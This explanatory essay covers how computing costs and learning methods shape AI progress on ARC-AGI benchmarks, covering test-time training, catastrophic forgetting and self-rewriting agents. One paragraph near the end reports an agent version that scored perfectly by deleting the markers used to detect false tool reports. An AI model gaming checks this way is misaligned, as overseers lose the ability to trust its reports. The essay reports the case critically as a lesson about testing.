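The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google released the model about 14 months after the o3 test. Hardware that improves 1.5 times a year would improve by a factor of 1.6 in that time, which would have reduced the price from $4,560 to about $2,800. The actual price fell by a factor of nearly 8,800, and the score went up.

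Most of the fall, a factor of 175, comes from making 6 attempts instead of 1,024. OpenAI could have made that change on the first day by accepting a lower score. Vahdati and colleagues also attribute most of the 390-fold fall from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro to fewer parallel attempts. The remaining factor of 50 separates the cheaper o3 run from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also solved 22 percentage points more. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, or 6.5 to 20 over 14 months, so the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 fell unusually fast.

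The starting price is also rather arbitrary. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost using the price of a later model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens. It had previously used o1-pro's price of $600 per million output tokens, which would put the same run at about $34,000 per puzzle.

Newer models have probably also learned more about this kind of puzzle in training. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe testing Gemini 3 Deep Think with grids of plain numbers and no mention of ARC. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's colour for each number, such as green for 3. They conclude that ARC data are well represented in its training data, though they can't say how much this raised its score. The o3 preview had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. Some of the cost of adapting has therefore moved from solving the puzzles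 to training the model, and doesn't appear on users' bills.

### When more search still helps

ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, keeps the same format, but its rules combine more steps. Developers again raised scores by paying for more search. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of puzzles at $0.81 each, according to Chollet and colleagues. The company Poetiq had the same model propose, check and revise solutions in a loop, which solved 54% at $31 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 77% at $0.96 each without that loop, so a better model raised the score more than spending about 38 times as much on the old one.

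Some of the money seems to go to retrying failed requests rather than to search. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver that reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle on ARC Prize's official test and 76.1% at $19.69 on public puzzles. During the public run, 84% of its requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. The paper suggests that requests failed at least as often in the official test, and that the retries doubled the price.

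Organising the search better can also reduce the computing needed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested two harnesses, programs that direct a language model's steps and pass its results along. With a freely downloadable model and no special training, they solved 57.5% of puzzles at $0.25 per puzzle and 67.25% at $0.62. A 2024 system solved 53.6% at about $29 per puzzle. The systems used different models and test procedures, so the hundredfold saving is only a rough comparison.

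On ARC-AGI-1, cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people. But these puzzles suit search unusually well, because the solver can test each candidate rule against the example pairs without help and rule out any that fails to reproduce them. Chollet and colleagues think current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if their training covered the relevant knowledge and the task provides a way to check answers. Faster hardware makes search cheaper when both conditions hold, but it can't supply a missing check, and collecting knowledge in a new field takes specialised human work.

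### Memory in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to try things and remember what happened. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts and reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One failure it identifies is that a model could finish a level without learning how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July that model had reached 30.2% on the games, 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

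Part of the problem was that the test software dropped the oldest messages once a game's record exceeded 175,000 characters, so a model could lose the observations it had used to work out the rules. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* describes the effect of keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher while writing less text. It needed less computing because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

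ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, which measures how much experience a player needs rather than how much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a newer model, needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. A system that learns a game in few actions can still use a lot of computing to choose each one. If it can also learn to use real equipment in few actions, faster computers will help it more than they would help a system that needs millions of trials.

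### Training on the puzzle in hand

A record of past moves disappears when the game ends, and the model's weights stay as they were. Test-time training changes the weights for the task in hand. An ARC puzzle has too few examples for ordinary training, so the solver makes more:

1. It hides the answer of one example pair and treats the remaining pairs as the examples. With three pairs, this gives three practice puzzles.
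2. It rotates and reflects them. There are eight orientations, which makes 24 puzzles.
3. It swaps the colours, which gives thousands more.
4. It trains the model briefly on a selection of these, then asks it for the real answer.

To save work, developers usually leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. A low-rank adapter, a common type of addition, represents the change to those weights as the product of two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original number.

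Suppose a model with 8 billion weights trains on 500 practice puzzles of 2,000 tokens each. At six FLOPs per weight and token, this takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOPs, or 50 seconds on a data-centre chip at peak speed. Reading the original puzzle would take only about 0.03 seconds. Test-time training can therefore take over a thousand times as long as a quick answer and still be practical for a difficult question. It would be far too slow for a robot that has to react to a slippery floor, and faster hardware would help directly there.

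The method produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. Its entry also relied heavily on artificial puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners needed hundreds of thousands. A good supply of related examples seems at least as important as the final minute of training.

### Starting from a blank network

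CompressARC, the system described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trains a tiny network of 76,000 weights from scratch on each puzzle. Training penalises errors in the reproduced grids and the amount of information the network uses to produce them. A shorter description of the examples is more likely to capture the rule, so the network's output for the missing grid is often right. Solomonoff induction uses the same idea, but it searches through all programs, whereas CompressARC uses gradient descent.

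CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. Extra cards would let it work on many puzzles at once, but they wouldn't reduce the time per puzzle much because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If hardware gets 1.5 times faster each year, it will take over 17 years to cut the 20 minutes to one second.

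*BDH-CQ* (2026) shows how prior training can save time and money. Its 150-million-weight network was already trained on ARC-style puzzles, including artificial ones. It solves 29.5% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking 0.85 seconds and costing $0.0007 per puzzle on an H200 data-centre chip. That is about 1,400 times as fast as CompressARC, although part of the difference comes from the faster chip.

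CompressARC is limited by its design as well as its speed. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu designed the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike, which gives it a useful head start. But it has trouble with rules that involve counting or repeating an operation many times. A faster GPU wouldn't correct these errors unless the time saved went into a larger or better-designed network.

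The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the paper prize in 2025, suggests that better design can improve performance substantially. It has 7 million weights and revises both a draft answer and a set of internal notes for up to 16 rounds. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

### Why new learning overwrites old skills

Test-time training usually discards its weight changes after each puzzle. If a developer keeps them, every new task changes weights that earlier tasks also depend on. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the resulting loss of earlier learning in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

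A network with two weights is enough to show how learning a new task can spoil an old one. Suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into 2, and after training both weights are 1. The new task is to turn (1, 0) into 3. The second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the new task and its gradient is zero. Training therefore raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

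The weights 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. But the new example contains no information that would lead training to −1. Training on a computer a million times faster would produce the same weights, 3 and 1, in less time.

The simplest remedy is to train on old and new examples together, and faster computers help with this. If a system learns 1,000 tasks one after another and retrains on everything each time, it does about 500 times as much work as training on each task once. Hardware that gets 1.5 times faster each year would make up for that in 15 years. Mixing in only a small sample of old examples takes much less computation. Both methods require that someone kept the old data and is still allowed to use them, which often isn't the case for private conversations or for models that a company releases without their training data.

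Another remedy is to give each task its own adapter. This keeps training on one task from overwriting what the system learned for another, but the tasks no longer benefit from each other, and the system has to recognise which adapter to use in a new situation. A developer can instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. As tasks accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change, and new learning gets harder.

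### Models that write their own training data

In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT described SEAL, a method that lets a language model decide how to update itself. The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of implications. It then trains an adapter on this material and answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer training process rewards the model for material that leads to better answers, so the material becomes more useful over time.

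Training a model of 7 billion weights on a passage alone barely helped. Its score on questions about the passage rose from 32.7% to 33.5%. With material the model wrote before the outer training, it scored 39.7%, and with material it wrote afterwards, it scored 47.0%. Material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. On a few simplified ARC puzzles, a small model learned to choose its own practice examples and training settings, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

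Computing power limits SEAL. Testing one piece of training material means training the model on it and then asking the model questions, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Testing a thousand pieces one after another would take about 8 to 12 hours. Faster chips would shorten this, and so would more chips, since the tests are independent.

But when the group applied one update after another, the model's answers about earlier passages got worse. The reward depended only on the newest passage, so nothing in the training discouraged forgetting. More computing would have produced better updates, but the training still wouldn't have discouraged forgetting.

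Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that changing the training method can reduce forgetting. Idan Shenfeld, Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in 2025 that a model forgets more when training moves its answers on the new task further from what it would have written before. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the best of the model's own answers, moved them less than training on answers from elsewhere and led to less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. However, generating and scoring the model's own answers takes more computing.

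### Notes or weights?

Many commercial systems avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed and storing notes in files. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared the two approaches by giving each system 200 puzzles from 25 rules. A rule would appear a few times, disappear for about 30 puzzles and then return with new grids. On each puzzle, the system lost one point for each example pair it requested, up to eight, and one point for each wrong answer, up to eight. If it failed the puzzle, it lost all 16 points.

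After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze each system and tested it on new puzzles with the same 25 rules and on 100 rules it had never met. They compared its costs with those of an identical system that had kept nothing. These are the savings for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

| What the system keeps | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The example pairs for each rule | 37% | −1% |
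| The example pairs and a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the updated weights made the model better at rules it hadn't seen. When the model chose what to write in its notes, they saved nothing measurable, even on familiar rules. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 74% on familiar rules when the researchers told it to store one tested program per rule, but the 7% it saved on new rules was too small to distinguish from zero.

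Part of the 29% achieved with weights is knowledge from a better-informed teacher. Qwen learned by imitating GLM's replies in the situations that Qwen had reached, while GLM read expert guidance that Qwen couldn't see. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and a method in which the model teaches itself, but neither worked. So the most useful kind of learning in their test still depended on a stronger model that could already do the job.

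They also let one system learn from two or four users at once, each with different rules. The greater variety improved results on new rules, which suggests that the system had been getting too little varied experience. After the breaks, the system that updated its weights still remembered much of what it had learned. But both final tests use only ARC puzzles, so they don't measure whether the model got worse at anything else.

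### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve by changing the software around its language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, relying on tests instead of proofs. It repeatedly picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent examines a record of a task it failed, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. If the new version can still edit code, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

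The useful changes were ones a human programmer might make, such as more precise tools for viewing and editing files, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best. The success rate on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Test results are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they are noisy. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will solve three or fewer out of 10 about one time in six, so the first round of testing rejects some good rewrites. Picking the highest of many scores also favours lucky results. If none of the 80 rewrites in the SWE-bench run had changed anything, and every version had been tested on all 200 tasks, the highest score would still have been around 27% instead of 20%. The actual result was 50%, far more than luck would explain.

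Small improvements are much harder to confirm. If one agent solves 51% of tasks and another solves 50%, each would have to be tested on about 20,000 tasks for the gap to equal two standard errors. SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark, has 500. Rerunning each agent on those 500 tasks removes some of the randomness in its answers, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. As the easy gains run out, a lack of good tests may limit these systems before a lack of computing power does.

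Tests can also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to stop its language model from reporting results from tools it had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function would have a similar problem, because a proof can only show that a rewrite serves the stated goal.

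### The cost of a run

Zhang and colleagues estimated that one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per rewrite. At that cost and speed, few research groups can do the repeated runs they need to tell whether a change to the system helped. If the price of a fixed level of performance keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, one year later the same run would cost between $1,700 and $4,400. Hardware improvements alone would lower the cost to about $15,000.

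Better selection has also helped. In October 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. They had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how much its later versions will improve. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, their system reached 56.7% after 517 processor hours, compared with 53.3% after 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The scores differ by only two tasks, so the shorter running time is the more convincing result. That speedup equals about two years of hardware progress. On Polyglot, the speedup was nearly sevenfold, or almost five years of progress.

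### Do the gains carry over?

Agents that had improved with one language model also did better with others, and an agent that had practised on Python also did better in Rust, C++ and Go. This makes sense, because a better tool for editing files is useful in any language. But these are all programming tasks, which use the same skills an agent needs to rewrite its own code. An agent that got better at diagnosing illnesses wouldn't necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

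People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for proposing changes, and the system could not alter it. In 2026 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues tried to remove that restriction with hyperagents, which can rewrite the procedure too. They tested hyperagents on programming, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for simulated robots and grading answers to mathematics problems. The system added a lasting memory and ways of tracking its own performance, and some of these changes helped when the researchers moved them to a different field.

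This is the best evidence so far that such improvements can be general, though each field still had an automatic way to score results. The language model also stayed fixed, so the system could only make better use of what the model already knew. Letting agents retrain the model would remove that limit, but every candidate would then need its own training run, and the updates could overwrite old skills.
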